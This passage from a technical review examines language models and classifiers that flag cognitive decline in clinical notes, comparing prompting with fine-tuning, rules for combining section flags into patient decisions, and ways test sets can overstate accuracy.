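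A more likely cause is that the prompt fitted the refinement patients too closely. The amount of text may matter too. In the preprint, validation patients had about 11 notes each, compared with about 22 for refinement patients, so the model had fewer chances to find a concern in the validation patients. Chance may also have contributed. A sensitivity of 62% with 16 missed patients implies that the workflow found about 26 of 42 patients with a concern, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 75%.

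An independent expert re-examined the 16 misses and judged that in seven of them (44%) the model's "no" was a reasonable reading of the notes. Relabelling these seven patients as having no concern would raise sensitivity to 26 of 35, or 74%. Across all disagreements between the model and the reviewers, the expert sided with the model in 58%, according to Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*.

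This second review favours the model because the expert examined only cases where the model and the original reviewers disagreed. Mistakes they shared went unchecked, so the review could lower the model's error count but not raise it. The original reviewers had also seen the patients' complete records, whereas the model had only the notes, according to a news report on the workflow by Fierce Healthcare. A "no" from the model can therefore be a fair reading of the notes and still miss a patient with a known concern.

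The errors that the expert upheld occurred when the model missed concerns that appeared only in a problem list, without a description, or failed to recognise some clinical signs. It did better on full accounts of the patient's history.

Learning from misses is also harder than learning from false alarms. Tian and colleagues had labels for patients, not individual notes, so the Sensitivity Improver had no information about which of a missed patient's notes contained the concern.

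The group has released its method as Pythia, an open-source Python library that can also refine prompts for other tasks. Hossein Estiri, who leads the group, told TechTarget that it is "not a finished product". He also told Fierce Healthcare that each health system must adapt the workflow to its own patients. The workflow is autonomous only in revising the prompt, since a hospital still needs reviewers to label patients before the loop can start.

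### Results with newer models

GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so these studies probably understate what prompting can do now. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of model matters. It tested 46 models with the same prompts on 380 hospital notes, asking about 29 conditions one at a time. Dementia was not listed as a separate condition.

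| Model | PPV | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40.4% | 51.9% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 75.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 | 83.1% | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 78.8% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 75.6% | 72.5% |

About 31% of Llama 2's answers were missing or unusable. If these count as errors, its F1 falls to 17.9%, which is consistent with its poor result in the study by Du and colleagues. Among open models, larger size mainly improved PPV. The best open models matched the commercial ones, but Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the 2026 workflow, did much worse. A medical student and a junior doctor labelled separate sets of notes, so their agreement could not be measured, and small differences between models therefore mean little.

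Wu and colleagues also found that larger open models did better on the notes of dementia patients, although the best F1 scores were only 66% for home care assessments and 45% for nursing home assessments. Other groups have moved from finding concerns to judging the stage of decline, as Leng, He and colleagues (2025) did in *A GPT‐4o‐Powered Framework for Identifying Cognitive Impairment Stages in Electronic Health Records*.

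The most relevant test of a newer model is the 2026 study *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, in which GPT-5.2 marked 17 kinds of neurological problem, including cognitive impairment, in 100 notes. Its overall sensitivity was 0.92 and its PPV 0.73, according to the later paper *Phenotypic Diversity in Multiple Sclerosis*. These figures are close to GPT-4's on the Massachusetts sections, though the tasks differ. On review, 45 of GPT-5.2's 83 apparent false alarms were probably correct findings that the human annotators had left out. Some of the others were negation errors or problems that the patient had had only in the past.

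Newer models did better on the short free-text entries that doctors write in stroke registries. In *Decoding Complications* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 88.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.5% and Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, 87.2%. Rewriting the prompt raised GPT-5.4 to 92.4%, mostly by finding more true cases, and Qwen to 91.0%. MedGemma, a medical model the same size as Qwen, scored only 64.4% with the first prompt, so medical training does not guarantee better results.

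A newer model is not necessarily better at every task. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (2026) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was clearly better at medical questions (76.8% correct against 65.7% when the prompt included five examples), but results were mixed on text-processing tasks that require a fixed output format. Classifying notes is more like these text-processing tasks than like answering medical questions.

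None of these studies used the Massachusetts sections. A current model would probably raise fewer false alarms on them than GPT-4 did, but CD-Tron already makes so few errors there that the test could hardly detect an improvement over it.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Developing a prompt takes far fewer labels than training a model. Du and colleagues tuned their best prompt on 200 sections, whereas CD-Tron was trained on 4,949. Both methods still need a labelled test set, which has to be large because positives are rare.

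Fine-tuning usually outperforms prompting when labels are plentiful. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* (Burns, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and fine-tuned versions of Clinical-BigBird, a transformer for long clinical text, on predicting whether billing staff had coded a condition.

| Condition | Notes used for fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model, accuracy | GPT-4, accuracy |
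|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 149,702 | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Heart failure | 94,965 | 94.7% | 75.4% |

The comparison favours the fine-tuned models because they could learn the local staff's coding habits and were tested on notes from the same dataset they were trained on. Sakai and Lam also describe an older study in which a fine-tuned clinical model beat larger general-purpose models, including GPT-3.

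Fine-tuned models are also faster. Clinical-BigBird processed about 2,000 notes in two minutes, while GPT-4 took four to six hours, mostly because of heavier computation and data transfer. The delay matters less for overnight screening than it would during a consultation.

Cost depends mainly on how many questions the hospital asks. Burns and colleagues estimated that replacing the billing models at their hospital with OpenAI's models would cost between $115,000 and $4.6 million a year, mostly for 1,000 separate classifications of diagnoses. Screening for cognitive decline requires one question per note. At their prices and about 2,200 tokens per note, screening all 605,177 notes in the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues would cost about $3,100 with GPT-4.1 and about $80 with the cheapest version. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026), a study of lung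 disease notes, prices ranged from under $0.001 to $0.11 per question and note. At the highest price, screening the same notes from Wang and colleagues would cost about $67,000.

Prompted models are less stable than fine-tuned classifiers, which give the same text the same score each time if their weights are fixed. A generative model can answer differently in repeated runs, and its accuracy can change with small differences in the prompt's wording. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (2026) therefore recommends controlling the prompt, the settings and the output format, and testing the final prompt on notes not used to develop it. In *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries* (2025), F1 differed by about 0.5 between the best and worst prompts. The companies that host commercial models can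 also replace or withdraw them, after which a hospital has to test its prompt again.

Researchers can fine-tune a generative model before prompting it. In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* (2026), fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini gave consistent answers across repeated runs for all 122 test participants. Fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for all but one participant, for whom its answers split 9 to 21. The study used structured clinical data, so the gain in consistency may not carry over to notes.

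A generative model can quote a sentence that is not in the note, whereas a classifier cannot invent evidence because it returns only a number. Software can catch invented quotations by searching the note for the quoted words, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. This check works only if the prompt asks for exact quotations, as in Wang and colleagues' two-model pipeline of Med42 and GPT-4o. A real quotation can still be used to support a wrong answer, for instance if the sentence is about the patient's wife.

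Fine-tuning also makes it easier to trade missed cases against false alarms. A hospital with a fine-tuned classifier can lower the threshold to flag more patients without further training. Researchers can do the same with a prompted model only if the software reports the probability of "yes". Otherwise, they have to reword the prompt and measure the effect again.

Both methods can run inside a hospital. Estiri told Fierce Healthcare that Llama 3.1 8B would run on a good laptop, and the smallest GatorTron has 345 million weights, about one twenty-third as many. Open models that match the commercial ones need far more powerful machines, and Burns and colleagues put the price of a suitable server above $200,000. A hospital without one has to choose between a weaker local model and sending its notes to a secure commercial service.

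## From a flagged section to a judgement about a patient

CD-Tron and most of the other models classify one note section at a time, but a clinic has to decide whether to offer a patient a memory test. A patient with a few years of records can have hundreds of sections, and the software has to combine their scores into one decision. Depending on how it combines them, a classifier that is almost always right about sections can still flag a large share of healthy patients.

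### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule flags a patient if the model flags any section of the record. Tian and colleagues applied this rule to whole notes in their agentic workflow. Comparing the patient's highest section score with the threshold used to flag sections gives the same decisions, and clinics can also use that score to rank patients.

Averaging the section scores can hide the only genuine remark, as it can with the windows of a long note. If the man who got lost driving has 100 sections, and the model gives 0.90 to the one with his daughter's report and 0.01 to each of the others, his average is just under 0.02, which is lower than that of a patient whose sections all score 0.02. The majority vote that Hong and colleagues took over windows of text has the same weakness.

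A program can also count the flags, require them to recur over time, or pass the whole record to a second model.

### How false alarms add up

In the run for which Guan and colleagues published full counts, CD-Tron raised 8 false alarms on 1,927 negative sections, a rate of 0.415%. If a patient without cognitive decline has 100 sections and the errors are independent, the model has a (1 − 0.00415)¹⁰⁰, or 66%, chance of labelling all 100 correctly. The "any flag" rule would therefore have a 34% chance of wrongly flagging this patient.

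A patient can accumulate about 100 sections in a year. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, patients without a documented concern had a median of 22 notes in one year, or about 100 sections if each note had four or five.

For *n* sections with an error rate of *p*, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least two is that value minus the probability of exactly one, which is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

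| Negative sections in the record | At least one false alarm | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 19% | 2% |
| 100 | 34% | 7% |
| 200 | 56% | 20% |
| 500 | 88% | 61% |

Under either rule, people who see doctors often are more likely to get a false flag, whatever the state of their memory.

Small differences in specificity between classifiers also grow over many sections. Du and colleagues report a specificity of 98.7% for GPT-4, 99.1% for XGBoost and 99.6% for the majority vote of three models. Over 100 negative sections, these figures imply at least one false flag for 73%, 60% and 33% of patients, respectively.

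The 34% for CD-Tron is uncertain because it comes from only eight errors. The true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 0.8%, which would put the share of falsely flagged patients between 16% and 56%. The test sections also came from people who were later diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Their notes probably contain more borderline remarks than those of healthy people, and if so, the error rate would be lower in a general clinic.

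### What a second flag changes

The calculation treats errors in different sections as independent, but errors within one record tend to cluster. Doctors copy text from note to note, and a classifier with fixed weights makes the same mistake on every copy. In an extreme case, a patient's 100 sections might be ten texts that each appear ten times. The probability of any false alarm would then be only 4%, but every patient affected would have at least ten flags. Errors also cluster because of patients' circumstances. The record of someone who cares for a husband with dementia has many sections that could mislead a model, while most other patients' records have none.

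Assuming independence therefore probably overstates how many patients get a false flag under the "any flag" rule. It also overstates how much requiring a second flag helps, since patients with one false flag are more likely than average to have another.

Requiring two flags can also miss patients whose decline appears in the notes only once. If one of 100 sections records a concern, CD-Tron would almost certainly flag it, but the patient would reach two flags only if the model also wrongly flagged another section, which would happen about a third of the time.

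A better version of the rule would remove duplicated text and then require flags from different dates or different authors. This would deal with copying, but it would delay detection. If the man's daughter mentions his driving in spring and nobody writes about his memory again until the following year, the rule would flag him a year later than necessary.

### Fitting the rule to data

In 2021, Tyagi and colleagues ran their fine-tuned ClinicalBERT on 186,730 passages from 13,941 patients, about 13 per patient, and labelled a patient as impaired if the number of positive passages exceeded a threshold. They tried thresholds from 1 to 10 and chose 2.

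The researchers had no expert verdicts on these patients, so they relied on genetics. They grouped patients by their variant of APOE, the gene with the largest known effect on the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and compared the share the model flagged in each group with the share that had a dementia code or drug. With a threshold of 2, the model flagged 21% of patients with the high-risk variant and 17% in each of the other two groups. The shares with a dementia code or drug were 17% in the high-risk group and 11% in each of the others. The flags follow the expected genetic pattern, but the comparison cannot show whether the additional patients the model flagged were impaired, and the researchers checked only a few of them by hand.

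A year later, *NeuraHealth* (Tyagi, Magdamo and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed threshold with a logistic regression trained on expert verdicts. Its four inputs were the percentages of a patient's passages that ClinicalBERT had classed as impaired, not impaired and uninformative, and the total number of passages. This adjusts for the length of the record, since three positive passages out of 12 are stronger evidence than three out of 300.

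The regression reached a sensitivity of 0.91, a specificity of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.92. The reported accuracy of 0.88 does not fit these figures, because accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity. The test set was small, with 52 patients by one count in the paper and about 69 by another. The researchers also excluded patients with ten or fewer passages, who made up a quarter of the 921 available. These patients had the least written about their cognition and would be the hardest to screen.

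### A second model that reads the whole record

Counting flagged sections does not account for how one section can explain another. A large language model can read the sections together if the record is short enough or is condensed first.

In one of two tests of GPT-4o, reported in *Evaluating GPT's Capability in Identifying Stages of Cognitive Impairment*, Leng, He and colleagues (2025) had the model assign a Clinical Dementia Rating to 769 patients at a Boston memory clinic, using each patient's latest note. The rating runs from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe dementia) and covers memory, orientation, judgement, social life, home life and personal care. The researchers first deleted every sentence that mentioned the rating.

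A weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, measured agreement between the model's stages and the doctors'. A prompt with a fixed answer template scored 0.79. Adding excerpts from the official scoring guide raised this only to 0.80. The best prompt, which scored 0.83, had the model count how many of the six areas the note covered and state its confidence.

When the model erred, it tended to assign a more advanced stage than the doctors had. It was also overconfident, marking 618 of the 769 ratings as high confidence and only five as low. Kappa was 0.84 for the high-confidence ratings and 0.56 for the medium ones, so a hospital could send the medium and low ones to a human reviewer. The doctors may have caused some of the disagreements, because the researchers suspect that some clinicians gave an overall impression instead of applying the scoring rules.

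The second setting is closer to screening. Expert physicians reviewed three years of records for 860 Medicare patients and classed 530 as normal, 106 as having MCI and 224 as having dementia. GPT-4o summarised each outpatient note, combined the summaries in date order, summarised the result again and chose one of the three stages. Its agreement with the physicians, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.91 overall and 0.96 for the cases in which the physicians were most confident.

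This score may not be a good measure of how well the model recognises MCI, the stage that matters most for early detection. Leng and colleagues used quadratic weighting, which penalises confusing MCI with dementia a quarter as much as confusing normal cognition with dementia. A model that classified every normal and every dementia patient correctly but labelled all 106 MCI patients as having dementia would have a weighted kappa of 0.93 across the three groups, compared with an ordinary kappa of 0.76. The researchers also left out patients whom the physicians had placed between normal and MCI, who are the hardest to classify.

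Summarising can also lose information, a risk that kappa does not measure. If the first summary of a note about blood pressure omits the daughter's remark, no later step can recover it.

### Forecasting who will progress

*AD-BERT* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first attempts to use a transformer to predict a patient's next stage rather than judge the present one. The model used only progress notes written up to the MCI diagnosis to predict which patients would later be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, 396 of 3,657 patients progressed to Alzheimer's disease, as did 548 of 2,563 at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York.

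The researchers continued pretraining ClinicalBERT on about 37,000 notes from the Chicago patients. The model turned each section into a vector, and max-pooling combined the vectors by taking the largest value at each position. This resembles the "highest score" rule but works on hundreds of features at once, so one section can contribute evidence about memory and another evidence about daily life. A final layer converted the combined vector into a probability.

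Few patients progressed, so random training batches of four often contained no cases, and the models learned to predict that nobody would progress. Mao and colleagues solved this by giving every batch the same ratio of cases to non-cases.

| Prediction window | Chicago, AUROC | New York, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any time after the MCI diagnosis | 0.817 | 0.883 |
| Within 6 months | 0.772 | 0.672 |
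| Within 1 year | 0.697 | 0.673 |
| Within 2 years | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The headline results come from the first row, where a patient counted as a non-case if no Alzheimer's code had appeared yet, however short the follow-up. Non-cases had on average about 520 days of records after their MCI diagnosis, while cases took over 720 days to progress, so some non-cases had not been followed for long enough. For the fixed windows, the researchers kept only non-cases with enough follow-up, and the scores fell, perhaps partly because the training sets were smaller.

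Mao and colleagues describe the two-year forecast as the best because it had the highest F1 in Chicago, 0.506. But F1 rises with prevalence, and 31% of the patients in that comparison progressed. Flagging every patient would have given an F1 of 0.47. For the one-year forecast in New York, flagging every patient would have given an F1 of 0.29, higher than the model's 0.26.

Some of the notes also nearly gave the answer. The published example describes a man whose family was already unsure whether he had MCI or dementia.

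In newer work, a generative model reads the notes in sequence. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Dementia-R1*, put all of a patient's earlier notes into one document and asked a model with 7 billion weights whether the patient would have dementia at an assessment at least six months later. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and adjusts the weights to make them more likely.

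For each record, the model writes eight answers. The program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model learns nothing when all eight are wrong, as often happens with a hard yes-or-no question. The researchers therefore trained the model first to predict the patient's next test scores, which are much more numerous in the notes, and then to forecast dementia.

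On notes from a hospital in Seoul, the model reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.799 without its first stage. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model ten times as large, reached 0.834 with no special training, and the difference from 0.840 could be due to chance. About half of the test patients had dementia at the later assessment. All were already under care for cognitive disorders, so the model was forecasting decline among people whom doctors already suspected of having cognitive problems, which is a different task from finding such people in a general clinic. The model also predicted each patient's stage at the last assessment, not a first diagnosis, so some earlier notes may already have described dementia.

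### CARE-AD and the ten-year forecast

*CARE-AD* attempted a much longer forecast, using the records of US veterans. The cases were 1,000 people with at least two Alzheimer's codes, one of them from a specialist clinic. The researchers matched them to 3,627 controls with no dementia code, using age, sex, ethnicity, use of health care, other illnesses and neighbourhood deprivation. About 98% of both groups were men.

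A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B first picked out sentences about possible symptoms and sorted them into five types, such as memory problems, worries raised by others and a need for help with daily tasks. The program arranged the sentences by the patient's age to form a profile. Llama 3 70B then assessed the profile five times, prompted once each as a family doctor, neurologist, psychiatrist, geriatrician and psychologist. In a final call, prompted as an Alzheimer's specialist, it combined the five opinions into a verdict.

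The researchers repeated the test with notes that stopped at seven different times before the first Alzheimer's code:

| Notes stop before the first code by | Cases flagged | Controls flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 73% | 14% | 0.83 |
| 1 year | 66% | 21% | 0.76 |
| 2 years | 59% | 25% | 0.71 |
| 3 years | 54% | 29% | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 46% | 35% | 0.61 |
| 7 years | 43% | 38% | 0.58 |
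| 10 years | 38% | 43% | 0.53 |

The main claim is that the accuracy of 0.53 in the last row beat four ways of using the same language model without specialist roles. A single question scored 0.26, step-by-step reasoning 0.35, a vote among six answers 0.43 and six rounds of self-revision 0.45. But 78% of the test patients were controls, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 0.78. Only the forecast from the day before the code scored higher.

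At ten years, the system flagged controls more often than cases. Of the people it flagged, 20% later had Alzheimer's disease, compared with 21.6% of everyone in the test, so a flag gave no useful information. At seven years, it flagged cases slightly more often than controls, and from three years onwards the difference was clear.

Both baselines flagged more controls than cases. When asked a single question, the model flagged 25% of cases and 74% of controls. A method with no information would flag both groups at about the same rate, so something systematic must have pushed the answers the wrong way. One possible cause is the scoring, which counted every answer as a "yes" unless it explicitly ruled out Alzheimer's disease. Controls had fewer relevant sentences per year (60 against 99), and the model may have responded to thin records by recommending more tests, which would have counted as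 a "yes". That cannot explain the results of the random forest, which was trained on codes, drugs and laboratory results and flagged 26% of cases and 56% of controls. Whatever the cause, outperforming these baselines is not evidence that the notes predict Alzheimer's disease ten years ahead.

The better results close to diagnosis should also be read with caution. The researchers found by manual review that some patients had been diagnosed before the diagnosis code appeared, so the last notes may already have stated the diagnosis.

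### How early the flags come

An early warning is useful only if it comes well before the patient would have been diagnosed anyway. Du and colleagues report that the Massachusetts sections used for CD-Tron preceded the patient's MCI diagnosis by an average of 1.5 years in the keyword-filtered set and 1.9 years in the random set.

These averages do not measure how early a model gives warning, because they cover all labelled sections, most of them negative, from a four-year window. Sections spread evenly over that window would average 2.0 years before diagnosis, whatever they contained. The shorter average in the filtered set does suggest that doctors write more about cognition as the diagnosis approaches.

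To measure lead time properly, researchers would have to run the model on each patient's record in date order, note when it first raised a flag, and count the patients it never flagged. They would also need a comparison group of similar patients who stay well, because a false alarm three years before a diagnosis looks the same as an early detection, and under the "any flag" rule many patients will have one by chance. Only flags beyond the number in the comparison group represent real warning time.

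Du and colleagues acknowledge that their data are separate records, not patients followed over time, and propose studying how accuracy changes with time to diagnosis. The 2025 study of dementia patients at the same hospitals gives a rough upper limit of 3.7 years, the average time between the first recorded sign and the diagnosis among patients with such a sign.

### Adding codes and scans

Some systems combine notes with other data from the patient's record. Liu, Chen and colleagues built one such system, Cerebra, which trains a separate model for each kind of data (*A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment*, 2026). One model uses diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. Another processes the notes with a BERT-type encoder that gives more weight to informative sentences. A third uses measurements from scans, such as the volumes of brain regions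 or the thickness of layers in the retina.

A language model then combines the three risk estimates and their supporting evidence by proposing a conclusion and criticising it. This structured discussion gave better three-year forecasts than taking the lowest, highest or average of the estimates. Simple rules also did worse for combining section scores.

At NYU Langone in New York, the researchers tested how well Cerebra predicted a first dementia diagnosis in older patients with no recorded cognitive impairment:

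| Forecast | Cerebra, AUROC | Best single source, AUROC | Cerebra, AUPRC | Best single source, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| 2 years | 0.755 | 0.719 | 0.156 | 0.122 |
| 3 years | 0.801 | 0.735 | 0.201 | 0.174 |

Combining the sources helped in every comparison except the one-year AUPRC. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and MedGemma, which received the same data as text, reached an AUROC of at most 0.68. At the three other health systems in the study, Cerebra's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.79. The AUPRC values were low partly because few patients developed dementia (roughly 3% to 9%, depending on the site and forecast), but they were still about 2.6 to 6 times what guessing would give.

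Cerebra also predicted which patients with MCI would develop any dementia, a broader version of AD-BERT's task. Its AUROC was 0.641 after one year, 0.665 after two and 0.699 after three, close to AD-BERT's results for fixed windows but far below AD-BERT's 0.883. The coded record was the best single source, with an AUROC of 0.623 to 0.668, so adding notes and scans together raised it by only about 0.02 to 0.03. The target was again a recorded diagnosis, a limit that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

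The study also tested whether the system helps doctors. Six clinicians each estimated the three-year dementia risk of 40 patients, 20 with Cerebra's dashboard and 20 without. With the dashboard, their accuracy rose from 65.8% to 83.3% and their sensitivity from 58.0% to 87.8%. Specificity rose only from 73.5% to 78.7%. Half of the 40 patients were at high risk, a far larger share than in any of the four health systems. In ordinary use most patients would be at low risk, so overall accuracy would depend mainly on specificity, where the dashboard helped least.

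## How test data can flatter a model

CD-Tron missed only one of the 69 positive sections in its test set, but several features of that set make a high score easier to reach than it would be in a clinic.

### The same patients in training and test data

The 2021 study by Wang and colleagues took its training sections (data set I) from 1,969 patients and its test sections (data set II) from 1,161. The study covered only 2,166 different people, so 964 patients were in both sets. This means 83% of the test patients had also supplied training sections. Guan and colleagues used the same division for CD-Tron. They call the test sections "independent" and do not list the shared patients among their study's limitations.

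No section is in both the training and test sets, but a model can still score higher when the same patient is in both. Doctors paste old text into new notes, so a test section may repeat a paragraph from a labelled training section. Even without pasting, a doctor may describe one patient's problem in the same words for years. A model that has learned those words can score higher by recognising them, which it could not do with a new patient.

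The effect is probably small here, because data set I has only about 2.5 sections per patient, while most records contain far more. But the keyword filter favoured sections about cognition, which are the most likely to resemble the positive test sections.

Du and colleagues, who used the same data, acknowledge that the split was not by patient. As a check, they looked at the 267 test notes from the 196 patients who appear only in data set II, and their majority vote of three models classified all 267 correctly. If positives were as common there as in the whole test set, about nine of the 267 were positive. Detecting all nine would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 66%.

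The negative notes are more informative. The vote was wrong on 0.55% of all test sections, a rate that would give about 1.5 errors among 267. At that rate, a perfect score would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time. If the error rate were three times as high for new patients, the probability of a perfect score would be about 1%. The check therefore makes a large rise in false alarms unlikely but provides little evidence about missed cases. Du and colleagues ask for a larger test on new patients, and Guan and colleagues report no such check for CD-Tron.

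Assigning each patient to training or testing before sampling any text prevents this overlap. Researchers could still separate the patients in the Massachusetts data by dropping the 964 shared patients from the training set and retraining. About 1,005 patients and perhaps half the training sections would remain, and every test section would come from a patient absent from the training set. A smaller training set lowers scores by itself, so a fair comparison would use a model trained on a random half of the original sections.

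### Test sets without healthy people

Every patient in both data sets later received a diagnosis code for mild cognitive impairment (MCI), so the test includes no patients who had memory complaints but were never diagnosed with it.

The choice of patients also affects the labels. Wang and colleagues write that they knew each patient's cognition eventually declined, which made an early symptom more likely to be relevant. In a general clinic, many people with the same complaint never develop MCI, so the same sentence in a note is weaker evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the model's performance in a general population is unknown.

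Mentions of decline are also rarer outside such a group. In data set II, 3.5% of sections were positive. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, 1.2% of notes for people with normal test scores mentioned a concern. The share of sections would probably be even lower, since a note usually has several. With fewer true mentions to find, a larger share of a model's flags would be wrong.

A test that includes no healthy people can be misleading, as a study of clinical data other than notes shows. *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a model that sorts people into normal cognition, MCI and dementia. The researchers tested it on 151 patients at a Latvian dementia clinic, 138 with dementia and 13 with MCI. The model matched the neurologists' diagnoses for 133 patients (88.1%), but labeling every patient as having dementia would have matched 138 (91.4%). The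 model identified nine of the 13 patients with MCI (69%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 87%).

The paper emphasises that the model never classified MCI or dementia as normal cognition. The test could not measure the opposite error, because almost none of the clinic's patients had normal cognition. If the model were used for screening, most of the people it assessed would be healthy.

Researchers can fix this by sampling everyone in an age group at the same clinics over the same years, then following them to see who stays well. Leng and colleagues did part of this by including Medicare patients with normal cognition in their test of GPT-4o. The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues has the opposite gap from the 2021 one because it left out everyone with a low test score. The published results for CD-Tron cover only the 2021 patients.

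### Negative sections that are too easy

Data set II is a random sample, which is the right choice for estimating how a model would do on ordinary notes. But 1,260 of its 2,000 sections contain none of the 36 keywords on the experts' list, and all of these are negative. A model that has learned only to look for such words would get them right. If all eight of CD-Tron's false alarms were in sections with a keyword, its false-alarm rate on negative sections with a keyword was about 1.2%, three times its overall rate.

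All 69 positive sections contain a keyword, so a plain word search finds every one and has higher sensitivity than CD-Tron, which misses one. CD-Tron's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms, since 89.5% of its flags are correct, compared with 9.3% for the word search. Guan and colleagues instead stress that CD-Tron misses only one section, which they describe as crucial for clinical use.

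Easy negatives are also why an AUROC near 0.99 is not very informative on this test. Logistic regression reached 0.969 in the 2021 study, so the average positive section ranked above 96.9% of the 1,931 negatives. About 60 negatives still ranked above it, in a test with only 69 positives.

The keyword-free sections make up 65% of the negatives. If a model ranks all of them below every positive, which is close to the best it can do, its overall AUROC is 0.65 × 1 plus 0.35 times its AUROC on the sections with a keyword. Solving for the last term gives the lowest value it could have had on the harder sections:

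| Model | AUROC, all sections | Lowest possible AUROC, keyword sections | Negatives ranked above the average positive | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.969 | 0.911 | 60 | 0.762 |
| Random forest | 0.985 | 0.957 | 29 | 0.830 |
| XGBoost | 0.988 | 0.965 | 23 | 0.898 |
| Neural network | 0.997 | 0.991 | 6 | 0.929 |

The four models' AUROCs differ by 0.028 on all sections but by up to 0.080 on the harder ones. AUPRC separates the models even more clearly, because negatives that rank below every positive do not affect it. A model with a high AUROC can still miss many positive sections. The logistic regression that Guan and colleagues trained for comparison had an AUROC of 0.965, but it missed 29 of the 69 positive sections at the threshold they used.

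A paper can avoid the problem by reporting the AUPRC, the error counts, and separate results for sections with and without a keyword. It should also report the score of the keyword search, so readers can see what the model adds.

### Too few positive cases

With 69 positive sections, each one is worth about 1.4 percentage points of sensitivity. CD-Tron's 68 out of 69 is 98.6%, but another random sample of notes would probably have given a different figure. The Wilson interval estimates how different. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, its limits are

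(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.986 and *n* = 69, the limits are about 92% and 99.7%. At the lower one, CD-Tron would miss eight positive sections in 100, and at the upper one fewer than one in 300.

Guan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 98.3% ± 1.1%, but the ±1.1% is the standard deviation over five training runs, all evaluated on the same test sections. It does not measure how much sensitivity would vary with a different set of 69 positives.

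Comparisons between models are also less certain than they look. XGBoost missed five of the 69 sections and CD-Tron missed one. In the best case for CD-Tron, it caught four sections that XGBoost missed, and XGBoost caught none that CD-Tron missed. If the models were equally good, all four of those sections would favor the same model one time in eight. CD-Tron's higher sensitivity could therefore be luck, although it also raised fewer false alarms.

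Du and colleagues report that their three-model vote beat each single model on every measure, with p-values below 0.01. But the vote's sensitivity was 94.2% and XGBoost's was 92.7%, a difference of one section (65 versus 64), which cannot be significant at that level. The researchers created many artificial test sets by resampling the real one and compared the models with paired t-tests. They apparently treated each resampled set as a separate observation, which would make p arbitrarily small given enough sets. The vote's advantage in total errors, 11 versus 22, is better supported.

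More positive cases would fix this. To estimate a sensitivity of about 98% to within two points either way, researchers need 1.96² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.02², or roughly 190 positives. At 3.5% prevalence, that means labelling about 5,500 random sections. They could save effort by reading all of the roughly 2,000 sections that contain a keyword and only a sample of the rest, to check for cases the keywords miss.

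### Labels that come from the same notes

Hospital coders assign diagnosis codes largely by reading doctors' notes. A model trained to predict the codes from those notes can therefore succeed by finding the sentence that the coder relied on. Its score then measures how well it reproduces the codes, which may be wrong about the patient. *Automated Medical Records Review for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* points out that depression, poor sleep, an underactive thyroid or side effects of medicines can cause symptoms that lead to a code.

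The most extreme case is the 2026 study of intensive-care notes by Fatima and colleagues. Its reported accuracy of 99.999% is impossible for a test set of its size, and even a figure close to it would need explaining. The labels came from diagnosis codes, and the paper puts the precision of dementia codes in this database at 80% to 90%, so one or two in every ten coded patients may not have dementia. A model that recognised cognitive decline would classify those patients differently from the codes. Near-perfect agreement would mean that the model also reproduces the coders' mistakes.

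The researchers were aware of the risk and ran several checks:

| Check | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 99.999% |
| Diagnostic words and concepts removed from the notes | about 98.5% |
| Only notes from at least 6 to 12 months before diagnosis | about 96.8% |
| Labels shuffled at random among patients | about 33% |

The last result cannot show that the model avoided shortcuts, though they take it as evidence that it did. Shuffling breaks every connection between a patient's notes and label, so a model that copied the diagnosis from the text would fall to chance, as would one that detected subtle changes in language.

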